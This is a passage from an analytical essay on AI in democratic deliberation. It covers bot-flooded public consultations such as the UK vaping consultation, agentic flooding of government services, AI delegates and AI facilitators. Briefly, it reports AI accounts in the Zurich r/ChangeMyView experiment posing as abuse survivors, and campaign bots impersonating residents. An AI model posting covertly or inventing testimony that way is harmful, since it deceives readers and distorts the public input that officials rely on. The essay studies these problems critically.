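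On Stack Exchange, answers are the closest equivalent of political comments, because both contribute a view to a discussion that someone else started. Answers per question did not rise after the bans on AI-generated text. Total answers rose in the non-technical communities, but only in proportion to the increase in questions. The bans therefore provide some evidence that AI-generated text, or the expectation of it, discourages people from asking for help, but little evidence that it discourages people from contributing their views.

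In political debate, people also reply because they disagree, which they rarely do on question-and-answer sites. A bot that argues for ending the evening bus could provoke replies from residents who would otherwise have stayed silent. The number of human comments would then go up, but the residents would be arguing with an opponent that cannot change its mind and has no vote, while their neighbours' comments went unanswered. Researchers could not detect this displacement by counting comments, because they would need to know which accounts were bots.

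Bans are also harder to enforce now than in early 2023, because detectors miss much of what newer models write, especially in short comments. Moderators made mistakes even then. Pang and colleagues note that some Stack Exchange users complained that moderators had wrongly deleted their answers. In a council's forum, a similar mistake could remove the cleaner's comment because she had asked a chatbot to correct her spelling, and the council might never hear about the missing pavement.

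## Mass submissions to public consultations

Besides posting on an online forum, residents can tell the council about the missing pavement by responding to a *public consultation*. Before deciding something like the future of bus route 14, a council often publishes a proposal, invites anyone to respond by a deadline, and considers the responses. Respondents usually write to the council and never see one another's letters, so a consultation is mostly a way to give reasons to the people who will deliberate. LLMs have made it much easier to write a response.

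### Gathering reasons and counting heads

Officials can read consultation responses for facts and arguments they had missed, in which case one letter is as useful as fifty that make the same point. They can also count the responses for and against to measure public opinion. This count is poor evidence of what the public thinks because respondents choose themselves, but governments still publish the percentages.

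Suppose 300 residents respond about the evening bus, 200 of whom want to keep it, and the council's one official has time to read 300 responses. Someone then submits 3,000 machine-written responses in favour of ending the service. Measured support for keeping the bus falls from 67% to 6%. If the official spots the fakes and deletes them, it returns to 67%.

The extra responses also hinder the search for reasons. If the official picks 300 of the 3,300 responses at random, the chance that she reads the cleaner's letter falls from 100% to 9%. Responses from three thousand real residents using chatbots would have the same effect, and she couldn't fix it by deleting them. But an invented resident does little harm here if her point is easy to check, as with the ring road, which anyone can go and look at regardless of who reported it.

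Easily generated text also removes a signal of how much people care. When a formal letter took an evening to write, fifty letters showed that fifty people cared a good deal. That signal was never fair, since writing a letter is easier for a confident graduate than for a cleaner who finishes work at nine, but officials did learn something from it.

### The vaping consultation

A clear example of a distorted count comes from the UK government's consultation on smoking and youth vaping, which ran from 12 October to 6 December 2023. One question asked whether to restrict the sale and supply of disposable vapes. According to its report, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the Department of Health and Social Care received 118,756 responses, excluded 90,835 as the work of automated programs and analysed the other 27,921.

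Public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the episode in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), their study is the first peer-reviewed evidence of large-scale automated interference in a formal consultation on public health. Nearly all of the excluded responses opposed the restrictions, while 79.6% of the valid respondents who answered the question supported them.

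The table shows what the department would have reported if it had counted every response, assuming every valid respondent answered the question and every excluded response was a "disagree".

| Answer | Valid responses only | All responses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with restrictions | 22,225 (79.6%) | 22,225 (18.7%) |
| Disagreed | 5,026 (18.0%) | 95,861 (80.7%) |
| Didn't know | 670 (2.4%) | 670 (0.6%) |

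Support would have dropped from about four in five to under one in five. Respondents could skip questions, so there were probably fewer valid answers, and raw support would then have been even lower. With 20,000 valid answers, for example, it would have been about 14%. Maani and Gilmore put raw opposition at 81.3%, which fits the table only if "don't know" answers are counted as opposition.

Deleting the bots gave the department a better count of the people who had chosen to respond, but the 79.6% does not measure public opinion either, because the respondents were not representative of the population. People aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of the individual respondents but 8.7% of the population.

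### Scripts or generative AI

The evidence suggests that something simpler than AI generated the responses. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that every excluded response consisted only of multiple-choice answers, and all but two answered just three questions. The bots left all 27 boxes for written comments empty, so there was no text for an LLM to have written. Some of the press nevertheless attributed the responses to AI, including the Guardian and, on a news site for doctors, Bowthorpe (2026) in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*.

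The department found that the responses didn't match how a person moves through the form, and many were duplicates arriving at high speed from a small number of internet addresses. A short script can produce this pattern, and scripts were filling in web forms long before ChatGPT. Someone may have used a chatbot to write the script, but the published evidence doesn't suggest it, and Maani and Gilmore don't name a technology. The case shows how badly fake responses can distort a count, but it is hardly evidence about generative AI.

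Outsiders can't check the department's classification. It refused the researchers' first request for the responses because of the cost, then withheld technical data about them under legal exemptions, and finally released only their content. Thousands of identical responses from a few addresses could also have come from a campaign website that submitted a form on behalf of each real supporter who clicked a button, and outsiders can't easily rule this out. The department says it identified the bots unambiguously, and it may have better evidence than it has published.

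Nobody has established who sent the responses. Maani and Gilmore think the pattern fits earlier attempts by the tobacco industry to influence consultations, but they don't attribute the responses to anyone. The industry's interest wasn't straightforward, since 64% of the respondents who declared links to it and answered the question supported restrictions on disposables, though people who hide such links may want something else.

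The government went ahead with a ban. A spokesperson told the Guardian that the department's controls had worked, which seems true of these bots. An LLM-based campaign could vary its answers, fill in the comment boxes and follow the form's normal path, so the same checks would probably catch fewer of its responses.

### Agentic flooding

Other government services provide better evidence that LLMs are adding to what officials have to read. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define *agentic flooding* as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now use tools such as web search. The vaping bots would not meet the definition unless an LLM was running them.

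Schmitz and colleagues used an LLM to search 12 countries for affected services, from benefits offices to courts, and checked the results by hand. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made submission easier, demand had changed accordingly, and an official or a credible outside source had attributed the change to AI. Of 2,288 candidates, 84, in 11 jurisdictions, met all three criteria. Government officials had made the attribution in 58 of them.

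In 87% of cases, people used an LLM to write the text with little effort and did the rest by hand. Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. In the German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, some letters were more than 4,000 pages long.

Schmitz and colleagues attribute such surges to AI reducing the burdens of dealing with government: learning the rules, completing paperwork and coping with the stress of dealing with officials. These burdens lead many people to give up. Earlier technology has also reduced them. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. Part of a surge may therefore come from people who already had something to say but found the process too burdensome.

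Examples of consultations that received mass submissions include those on environmental impact assessments in Germany, local development plans in Britain and Japan's national energy plan. The Japanese authorities blocked some submissions by IP address. Officials in Germany and Japan dismissed responses in batches, and British officials began using AI to analyse the sentiment of large numbers of comments. If a dismissed batch contained a fact that nobody else had raised, the officials probably missed it.

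The dataset can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT's release. Text may dominate the dataset partly because officials recognise a chatbot's prose more easily than a form that an agent has filled in.

### Go-karts in Sydney, letters in Britain

In May 2026, a development application broke the City of Sydney's record of 800 submissions. Competing demands on a car park had put a go-kart track's lease at risk, and its operators appealed to their followers on social media. With help from AI, the followers sent 3,682 submissions, almost all in favour of the application, according to *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026), an article for the RadicalxChange Foundation, which promotes participatory technology. The operators boasted that the submissions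 came to 345,000 words, which would take council staff 45 days to read.

The 3,682 submissions averaged only 94 words each. At 240 words a minute, one person could read them all in 24 hours, or three working days. Forty-five days would allow nearly six minutes per submission, which is plausible if staff also have to log and sort each one. The main burden was therefore the number of submissions. A petition with the same number of names would have given the council almost as much information, but the supporters may have feared that it would count as one submission.

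In Britain, the more common concern is the length of messages. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes* summarises a Guardian report of 8 November 2026, in which a Labour MP's caseworker estimated that about half of the emails her office receives involve AI. Local government lawyers told the newspaper that complaints were often ten times longer than before, and that some reached 200 pages. According to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, Transport for London received a record 4,769 requests for information in 2025–26, only 5% more than its previous peak.

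These are complaints and requests, which officials often have a duty to answer one by one. The caseworker's estimate of "half" is an impression. Consultations may still suffer, since staff who spend the day on a 200-page complaint have less time for consultation letters about bus services.

### Fake people, real people and organisers

Submissions can look alike to an official with a full inbox, but their effect on deliberation depends on who is behind them.

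Submissions from fake people do the most damage. They make the count of responses worthless, and any personal testimony in them is false, as it was on r/ChangeMyView. They can also discredit real respondents on the same side, because opponents can dismiss genuine letters as fake. A fake submission is useful only for facts or arguments that hold up regardless of who sent them, and an honest operator could have submitted those under its own name.

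LLMs mostly widen access when real people use them to write what they think. An article in Local Government Lawyer, a trade publication, points to the benefit for people who previously had difficulty writing formal letters. The cleaner may be one of them. If a chatbot helps her describe her walk along the ring road in three clear paragraphs, the council learns a fact and counts a real person's response. Deliberation suffers when the chatbot also supplies the reasons, because a thousand such letters may contain few distinct arguments and each takes time to read. But a rule against AI text would punish the cleaner as well as the resident who had no view about the bus until a chatbot gave him one.

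Organisers who collect mass submissions from real supporters are harder to judge, and they don't need AI. Maani and Gilmore report that campaigns accounted for 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to an earlier British consultation on plain packaging for tobacco. Davey (2023) reports in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* that 26% of individual vape users' responses to a government consultation contained text from a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry. The industry's arguments thus reached the government without the declaration of interests that the industry would have had to make if it had submitted them itself.

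Mobilising people is an ordinary part of democracy, and a trade union does nothing wrong by openly asking its members to respond to a consultation on bus services. The number of letters shows how many people the union could mobilise, but not how many reached the same view independently. When supporters all use one template, officials can see this at once and file 10,000 copies as a single argument. An LLM can word each supporter's letter differently, which hides the organiser and makes officials read the same argument repeatedly. A campaign that disguises its own text as thousands of separate opinions has much the same effect on officials as inventing people.

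### What the remedies cost real participants

Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. Remedies vary a lot in how much harder they make it, and for whom.

| Remedy | What it reduces | Main cost to real participants |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Fake people | Anonymity, and access for people without documents or digital skills |
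| Word limits | Long submissions | Room to explain a complicated case |
| AI summaries | Reading time | Officials may never read what they wrote |
| Random selection of respondents | Fake people and campaigns | Everyone not selected loses the chance to respond |
| A mini-public instead of open comment | Fake people, campaigns and reading time | The same, plus days of work for the few who are selected |

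Strong identity checks would stop most invented residents, and Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity into the most exposed services. These checks would do nothing about real people sending long letters. They could also deter the cleaner from responding if she fears her employer will find out that she complained about getting home from work. A system that confirmed she lived in the town without giving the council her name would reduce that risk. Among weaker checks, CAPTCHA puzzles no longer reliably tell people from machines, and a limit on responses per internet address could block hospital staff who share a network.

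Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to try fees, caps on submissions and other forms of friction first, because they are quick to introduce. These measures deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most, and may not deter a determined campaign at all. Some British public bodies have begun to set word limits, which are milder but easy to get around. The vaping consultation allowed 300 words in each comment box, so one person could still write 8,100 words across all 27 boxes. A 300-word limit would not have helped in Sydney, where the average submission was under 100 words.

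Summarising responses with AI requires no extra work from participants. The UK government has built a tool called Consult that sorts responses into themes. DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announces that officials will soon use it on major consultations without reading every response, though they will still review the themes and how the tool has sorted responses. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because software already grouped individuals' comments by their wording in the vaping consultation, and officials reviewed the groups with a sample of quotations. Officials sorted organisations' comments by hand, so they were already less likely to read an individual's comment than a company's.

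A summary can leave out points that only one person mentions. Scully and Henderson propose software that looks for positions supported by people who otherwise disagree. It would count ten thousand letters with the same message as one view, so a campaign would gain nothing by sending more. But it could overlook the missing pavement, because only one cleaner knows about it. A campaign could also invent residents who disagree about everything except the bus, since LLMs are good at playing varied characters. Scully and Henderson rely on checks of where submissions come from to catch this, which brings back some of the drawbacks of identity checks. Officials could recover some of the lost facts by personally reading every response that the software can't fit into a theme.

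Random selection stops mass submissions from distorting the count. If the council draws 1,000 residents from its records and asks only them, nobody can add bots or extra supporters. Low response rates could still skew the result. The larger drawback is that most of the people with the most to tell would not be asked. In a town of 50,000 where 200 people depend on the evening bus, a sample of 1,000 would include about four of them.

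A mini-public chosen in the same way would understand the issue far better than people filling in a form, but with perhaps 50 members it would exclude nearly everyone, including the cleaner. Where the law guarantees a right to comment, the council may not be allowed to replace the open consultation. Schmitz and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether governments may restrict open channels.

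The drawbacks are smaller if officials measure opinion with a random survey and collect facts and arguments through a separate open call, with no published percentages for anyone to inflate. A bot campaign would then have much less to gain, though it could still overwhelm officials with text. The council could reduce that risk by publishing submissions as they arrive, so that residents can see when someone has already made their point, but respondents would have to accept that their neighbours can read what they wrote. The British charity mySociety runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a site that publishes requests for information and the answers. Its *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) similarly argues that each public request reduces the need for duplicates.

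If the issue were important enough to justify a mini-public, its members could work from the same submissions. The cleaner would have almost no chance of a seat, but one sentence from her about the ring road would be enough for a member to ask the council's transport officer why the road has no pavement.

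## Whether a machine can be a participant in deliberation

Deliberation is an exchange between people who will live with the result, and many theorists think a machine cannot join it, however good its arguments sound. On this view, the origin of a contribution matters even though the council can check a claim like the cleaner's point about the missing pavement, whoever reported it.

### The case against machine participants

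Their argument runs as follows:

1. To take part in deliberation is to make claims that one sincerely holds and can be held to.
2. An LLM has no stake in the outcome, no vote and nothing to answer with.
3. An LLM can therefore supply text for a deliberation, but it cannot take part in one.

The first premise comes from Habermas. On his account, people who seriously tell someone something claim that it is true, that it is right by norms both sides should accept, and that they mean it. The listener may challenge any of these claims, and the speaker is then expected to respond. When the cleaner writes that the council should keep the evening 14 because the ring road has no pavement, a neighbour can dispute that the pavement is missing or argue that getting staff home is the hospital's job. She can meet both challenges with evidence and argument. If he doubts that she means it, he has to see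 whether she acts as if she does, for example by coming to the council meeting after a long shift, because arguing won't help.

The premise also rests on the idea that citizens owe one another reasons. Landemore's *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?* traces this idea to the theorist Joshua Cohen, who holds that citizens justify the terms of their life together by arguing in public as equals. People owe reasons because they impose rules on one another. A resident who campaigns to end the evening bus owes an explanation to the cleaner who will have to walk. The cleaner and a chatbot owe each other no explanation, because the chatbot imposes nothing on her and will never need the bus.

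The second premise, that a participant needs a stake or a vote, is easier to dispute. Assemblies invite transport experts from other cities to speak, although they have neither. But organisers treat these experts as witnesses rather than members, and an expert who misleads an assembly can damage her career. A chatbot can reply to questions faster than any person, but it can't be held accountable for its claims. If it gives the wrong cost for a minibus, it loses nothing, and another copy of the same model may be defending the opposite side in the next thread.

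Philosophers disagree about whether LLMs have beliefs, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer, because a model with firm convictions would still have no vote in the bus decision. However, an AI agent could become answerable in a limited way if it kept one name and one memory for years and people stopped listening to it once it had misled them. The second premise describes how people use LLMs now, and it may not hold for every future system.

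### Reasons that stand on their own

The opposing view is that a reason's worth does not depend on its source, so ignoring a sound argument because a chatbot made it is as foolish as ignoring one because a rival made it. Supporters of this view can cite Habermas himself, who holds that only the "unforced force of the better argument" should move people in formal political debate.

Defenders of the first view can accept all this, because they claim only that the machine is not a participant. Members of an assembly can learn from a library book, which is not a participant either. The two views conflict over contributions that lose their worth if nobody vouches for them, which include much of what people say in a deliberation.

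The cleaner's account of walking home for three weeks is evidence of what happens without the bus only if somebody did it. "I would pay £20 more in council tax to keep the 14" is useful to the council only if someone would pay. The chatbot's paragraph about the bus also proposed an hourly service as a compromise. If the supporters' group proposes this, the council learns that an hourly bus might end the dispute, because the group has indicated that it would accept one. The chatbot's proposal gives the council the same idea without indicating that anyone would accept it.

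The source-independent view is therefore right about arguments and facts that others can check, but wrong about testimony, statements of priorities, offers and the number of people on each side.

### Seven hard cases

| Case | Who holds the claims | Who can be held to them |
|---|---|---|
| Ghostwritten speech | The speaker | The speaker |
| Form letter | The signer, at least the conclusion | The signer for the conclusion, the organiser for the reasons |
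| Translator | The person speaking | The person speaking; the translator only for accuracy |
| Devil's advocate | Nobody | The advocate, for arguing the role fairly |
| Anonymous post | The poster | The poster, but only within the thread |
| Labelled bot | Nobody, or its operator | Its operator, if readers know who that is |
| Bot posing as an abuse survivor | Nobody | Nobody, until someone exposes the operator |

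A minister who delivers a ghostwritten speech adopts it, and can't blame the speechwriter if a journalist challenges it. Sincerity therefore doesn't require authorship. By this standard, a cleaner takes part fully if a chatbot drafts her letter and she stands behind it. A resident who posts a chatbot's paragraph without thinking about it has adopted it only in name. If a neighbour asks whether an hourly bus would wait for people who finish work at nine, the resident may have no answer. People who sign form letters are often in the same position.

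An argument against machines as participants in deliberation has to be about whose claims the words express. If it were about what produced the words, it would also exclude anyone who relied on machine translation. A translator can produce every word the rest of the group hears without taking part in the deliberation.

The devil's advocate is the hardest case for the first premise, because he improves the discussion by saying things he doesn't believe. His listeners know this, so he deceives nobody. He can also step out of the role and admit that his own arguments have persuaded him. A bot's label makes it equally clear that the bot doesn't mean what it posts, but the bot has no view of its own to return to. People can still use its posts as they would use a list of objections, and nobody owes it a reply.

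If answerability required a real name, a cleaner who was afraid of her employer could not take part. Under a pseudonym she can still defend her claims and change her mind, which is most of what the other participants need from her. But a covert AI participant can imitate all of this in text, so the suspicion that such accounts create falls hardest on people who, like her, need a pseudonym.

Some of the AI accounts in the University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView posed as abuse survivors. Someone who thinks sources don't matter could correctly say that any argument in such a comment is just as good without the invented past. But readers who believed the story gave the comment extra weight, and they can't correct for this unless they learn that the story is false.

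### Being a machine, hiding it and having no one answerable

A person who invented the same abuse would wrong readers in the same way. Objections to AI participation often mix three failings that can occur separately.

If a council runs a labelled bot to present the case for ending an evening service, and names an officer to correct its mistakes, the only remaining objection to the bot is that it is a machine. The bot should not count as a resident or have a vote, but residents can use its arguments.

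The main complaint against the Zurich experiment was that the researchers hid that a machine had written the comments. Someone was eventually held accountable, since the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. People can also hide who they are, as in the earlier example of a councillor who posts as a retired bus driver. Readers can't be expected to notice machine authorship, since people in the *Question Time* study rated machine-written answers as more authentic than the real ones.

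An accurate label doesn't make anyone answerable for what a bot posts. If an unknown operator runs a clearly labelled bot and it posts a false figure, readers know a machine wrote the figure but have nobody to ask for a correction.

Of the three problems, being a machine is the least serious, because a machine can be useful to a deliberation without being a member of it. Concealing that a participant is a machine does the most damage to testimony and head counts, and the lack of an operator does the most damage when the machine makes a mistake. Rules that only require labels or only ban bots therefore leave much of the harm in place.

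### Speaking for people who are absent

Some designers use machines to speak for people who are absent from a discussion. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool named after a therapy technique in which an empty chair stands for an absent person. The tool transcribes a group's discussion live, and GPT-4o then invents three people whom the decision would affect. Each has a job, an income, a political leaning and a life story, and at least one must have little interest in the topic. When the facilitator clicks on one of them, the tool displays a first-person statement of what that person disagrees with in the discussion and thinks is missing from it. The tool can also draft a question for the group to put to experts.

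Fulay and Roy tried the tool with 19 students at a three-day assembly on their university's climate targets. The students had volunteered, most already cared about sustainability, and the assembly included no staff or local residents. In four groups, they spent half an hour on questions for an expert panel and then half an hour with the tool. They rated it highly for starting discussion about missing perspectives (an average of 6.16, apparently out of 7) and lower for the questions it generated (5.42).

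Two groups took up the worries of invented small-business owners and proposed asking the panel about costs to such businesses. The students left most of the generated questions off their lists, and some found the questions too general. The prompt may be the reason, because it included an instruction to keep the questions "relatively general".

The students' average reported empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability also rose, from 4.84 to 5.53. But they answered before the assembly began and again after a day that included other discussions, and there was no comparison group without the tool. Fulay and Roy don't attribute the change to the tool alone.

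Fulay and Roy acknowledge that they did not consult local business owners or university staff, the kinds of people the tool portrayed. This is the study's most important gap. One student wanted to hear from the invented business owner because he seemed to represent "people like my mom", so real owners were probably not hard to find. Another warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

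In a debate about buses, a night worker invented by an AI would surely argue for a safe way home, which anyone could have guessed. But she would not know about the missing pavement, as a real night worker would, unless somebody had already mentioned it.

Organisers could test whether such a voice is faithful without much difficulty. Before running the tool, they could ask 30 shop owners for their objections to a plan. They could then count how many of these the invented owner raised, and ask the 30 whether they would sign its statement. Nobody can run this test for people who are not yet born. Fulay and Roy suggest drawing on input from the communities concerned, and note that people who have no control over their portrayal may feel misrepresented. A clumsy portrayal could also make a group's real concerns look worse.

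One student proposed that the tool could raise missing points without inventing people to hold them. Other students valued the invented life stories because they made the concerns concrete. One facilitator suggested presenting the exercise as role play, which would put the tool in the same position as the devil's advocate. That would help, but an invented life story still affects readers much as testimony does, even when they know it is fiction.

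Flechtner objects to treating LLM contributions as independent reasoning, and he includes voicing missing perspectives among the uses that implicitly do this. That criticism seems too harsh on the student assembly, where people did the weighing and discarded most of what the tool proposed. His evidence also comes from groups made up only of LLMs, in which assigning the agents different viewpoints did not improve the group's reasoning. The criticism would apply if organisers gave the invented shop owner a vote or reported that they had heard from small businesses.

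Rountree and Gastil (2026), in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, defend hypothetical deliberations run with participants or on their behalf, as long as these support human judgment rather than replace it. For example, a council could run one before an assembly to find objections missing from its briefing material.

### Delegates that speak for their users

An AI delegate speaks for a particular living person, who can check what it writes. Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define representation as making someone's preferences present in a collective decision through a proxy. By their standard, a good proxy leads the group to the same outcome it would have reached with the person there. They fine-tuned LLMs to stand in for people in groups seeking consensus, and found it feasible.

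A single delegate can meet this standard too easily. Suppose 100 residents send delegates to vote on the evening bus, and 70 of the residents want to keep it. One delegate that gets its user's view wrong won't change the result. If a quarter of the delegates on each side are wrong, the vote is still 60 to 40 for the bus. But if all 25 mistaken delegates represent supporters of the bus, because the model is biased towards saving money, the bus loses by 55 to 45. The direction of the mistakes matters most, and they are likely to lean the same way if the delegates run on similar models.

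Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, report on a public website where such delegates are already at work. It had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions by late May 2026. It works like this:

1. The agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views.
2. At intervals that the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows the user well enough. Users can also send it to a particular deliberation, and it then interviews them on that topic first.
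3. In each deliberation, it writes a short opinion for the user and ranks the candidate group statements, to which it can add one of its own. A voting rule that compares the statements in pairs picks the winner.
4. The user can edit or withdraw anything, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email points out a recent action that may have misrepresented the user.

Agents wrote more similar opinions from memory than after an interview on the topic. Average similarity within a deliberation, on the same kind of scale as in the Thanksgiving experiment, was 0.745 for opinions written from memory and 0.649 for those written after an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Longer memories did not make the opinions less alike, and agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, wrote equally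 similar opinions (0.747). Low and colleagues suspect that the models' default views on a topic were replacing what the agents knew about their users.

That is plausible, but only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 written from memory. Users who completed an interview may also have had more distinctive views to begin with. The study did not compare an agent's opinion with what its user would have written, a comparison that would settle the matter.

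Two LLMs compared the site's winning statements with statements from nine other methods, and the site's seemed to represent the participants better. The LLMs read each agent's profile and opinion, then chose between two statements. One LLM preferred the site's statement to a simple AI summary in 62% of clear verdicts, and the other did in 93%. Against a summary written to be specific, the figures were 26% and 87%, so the result depends heavily on the judge. The users did not rate any statements.

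Most users probably never checked their delegates' work. Of 91 people whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The agents may have been nearly always right, but the similarity of the opinions makes that less likely. Correcting an agent's memory changes what it writes next but not what it has already written in similar deliberations, so a more active agent leaves more mistakes uncorrected. The site also has no way to distinguish edits that fix an agent's error from edits that reflect a change of mind.

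It would be fairer to check by asking users for their own view on a random sample of topics before showing them the agent's version, and publishing how often the two matched. Interviewing users on every topic would probably improve the match, but it would take up the time that delegation is meant to save.

Even a perfect match leaves open which view a delegate should represent. In the earlier example, Ben changed his ranking of the bus options after learning there was no money for taxis. A delegate that reported his old ranking would represent what he thought before he learned this, and one that changed the ranking would be guessing how he would react. Members of parliament face the same choice between following their voters' opinions and using their own judgment, but voters can ask them to explain their choice and can vote them out.

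It is also unclear whether delegates deliberate. On Habermolt they read one another's opinions and rank statements, but don't discuss anything directly. Their users are absent for most of the process, and Low and colleagues leave open whether users' own views change as a result. The site is therefore closer to an elaborate vote than to deliberation as usually defined.

Users could in principle answer for what their AI delegates write, but only if they have read it. A delegate whose user approves each opinion is like a speechwriter, but one that posts opinions its user never sees is attributing views to someone who hasn't endorsed them.

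### Formal decisions and the informal public sphere

Such mistakes matter more when the result is binding. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali believe that LLMs should be kept out of formal democratic decisions but may help the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, organise and hold leaders to account. Enríquez and colleagues adopt this position, arguing that the benefits of deliberation, such as greater empathy and changed preferences, come from people deliberating themselves.

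The line between formal and informal resembles Habermas's division of politics into two tracks, which Landemore describes. In the formal track, parliaments, courts and agencies argue and make decisions. In the informal track, people use newspapers, associations and conversations to raise issues that the formal track should address. Formal decisions impose rules, so the people who make them owe a justification to those affected. A machine that votes or stands in for a voter breaks that relationship, but a chatbot that explains the council's transport budget to a resident does not.

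Machines can still do harm when they are kept out of formal decisions. Covert bots do much of their damage in the informal public sphere, which Habermas concedes is more exposed than parliaments to unequal power and distorted communication. Protection there has to come mainly from disclosure and answerability. Taken literally, a rule against machines in formal decisions would also keep an AI translator out of a citizens' assembly with formal powers, although translators make no claims of their own.

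Landemore wants to use AI inside the assemblies. She argues that deliberation works only in groups of up to a few hundred people, while democratic legitimacy calls for including everyone. France tried to do both in the Great National Debate of 2019, with around 10,000 town-hall meetings and 1.9 million online contributions. She estimates that about 1.5% of the population took part, and most of what they did was not deliberation. The government's website did not let people reply to one another, and the local meetings had no facilitators to make sure everyone could speak.

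She proposes running thousands of randomly selected assemblies and repeatedly reshuffling their members, so that people keep meeting new arguments. She suggests that 10 to 15% of the population might be enough. In France that would mean 6.7 to 10 million people, or 67,000 to 100,000 assemblies of 100. Staffing so many meetings with people would be very expensive, so she would have AI facilitate, translate, check facts and group similar arguments. AI could also detect when members had stopped hearing anything new.

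Landemore would still have people do the reasoning. She rejects systems that only combine citizens' written opinions into a policy, because even a detailed picture of those opinions lacks the exchange of reasons that gives laws their legitimacy. Her view would therefore rule out letting Habermolt make laws, as would Lazar and Manuali's. But she considers using AI to predict what a fully inclusive deliberation would conclude, and thinks that better decisions might outweigh some loss of legitimacy. The published version of her paper, *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, answers its title question with "a qualified yes."

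One of Landemore's proposals strengthens the case for caution. AI could pick out ideas that spread quickly in one assembly and, once the proper authorities had vetted them, introduce them in others. She recognises that this could spread hostility to minorities and suggests an ethics committee as a safeguard. A system that chose which ideas thousands of assemblies heard would have far more influence than a labelled bot arguing in one of them. The sincerity argument would not apply to it, because it would make no claims itself, but somebody would still have to answer for what it selected and left out.

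Other critics object to the assemblies themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that mini-publics rely on the implausible idea that democracy can do without power relations. Random selection helps by making it harder for people to buy or talk their way into an assembly, but it doesn't limit the power of whoever sets the agenda or supplies the software.

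*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, calls for a citizens' assembly to set the pace of advanced AI development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and AI companies. Full independence would be hard to achieve, because its members would speak dozens of languages and some of the best AI translators come from the companies whose pace they would be setting.

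## AI facilitators in human discussions

Landemore's plan for thousands of citizens' assemblies depends on AI being a good facilitator. Because a facilitator takes no side, most objections to machine participants don't apply to it. It still has to improve the discussion, and several experiments have tested whether it does.

### What facilitators do, and when AI can help

In a mini-public, a facilitator typically sits with a group of about ten people. She makes sure that everyone gets to speak and keeps the group to its agenda. If the group is discussing a bus service, she notices when it has spent twenty minutes on the cost without mentioning the passengers. She asks members to clarify vague points, steps in when one insults another, and keeps her own views to herself. Facilitators of online discussions have an equally varied job, which Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025) describe in *PerspectiveMod*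 as going beyond content moderation.

Each AI system in the experiments below does only a few of these tasks, at a particular point in the process.

| When the AI acts | What it does | Example from the bus debate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | Asks each member questions in private | Asks Ben how the council's taxis would work |
| During the discussion | Manages turns, discourages insults or raises missing arguments | Mentions night workers when nobody else has |
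| When someone has written a draft | Suggests a different wording | Turns "you don't care about nurses" into a question about how nurses would get home |

The risks of an AI facilitator depend partly on when it acts. Before a discussion, it can't interrupt anyone, but it talks to people where nobody else can challenge it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that such a system could teach people about the topic or coach them in expressing their views, and warns that the rapport it builds adds to the risk of manipulation. During the discussion, everyone can see what the AI does and ignore it, but it takes up the group's time and attention. Help with drafts comes closest to writing people's contributions for them.

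### Seven minutes with a questioning chatbot

Some deliberation happens in people's own heads, as they weigh what they have learned and imagine how others see it. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this "deliberation within". But people who think alone tend to collect reasons for what they already believe, because nobody contradicts them. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions from a chatbot would help. The team, from Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recruited Americans online and analysed data from 1,173 of them in 391 groups of three.

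Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) to work, study or volunteer, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Everyone first read a short neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes on a randomly assigned activity. Some talked with the chatbot. Others wrote a statement alone, guided by questions about their view, their main reason for it, what they knew and what they assumed, and how someone who disagreed might reason. The rest watched an unrelated video. Finally, groups of people who had done the same activity discussed the policy by text for ten minutes, without any AI.

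The chatbot's instructions covered the same points as the written questions but told it to have a natural conversation, in replies of two or three sentences. It could raise one competing consideration, but not a series of objections, which might make people defensive. It was told not to praise or criticise anyone's view, and it could not search the web. In the bus debate, it might have asked Ben whether he knew or was assuming that the council would pay for taxis, but it couldn't have told him that there was no money for them.

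An LLM then scored every relevant message on an adapted version of the DQI. The main change was replacing the category for interruptions with one for responding to other speakers. Li and colleagues summed each message's scores in the seven categories and averaged the totals within each group. The table gives the differences between conditions as Cohen's d.

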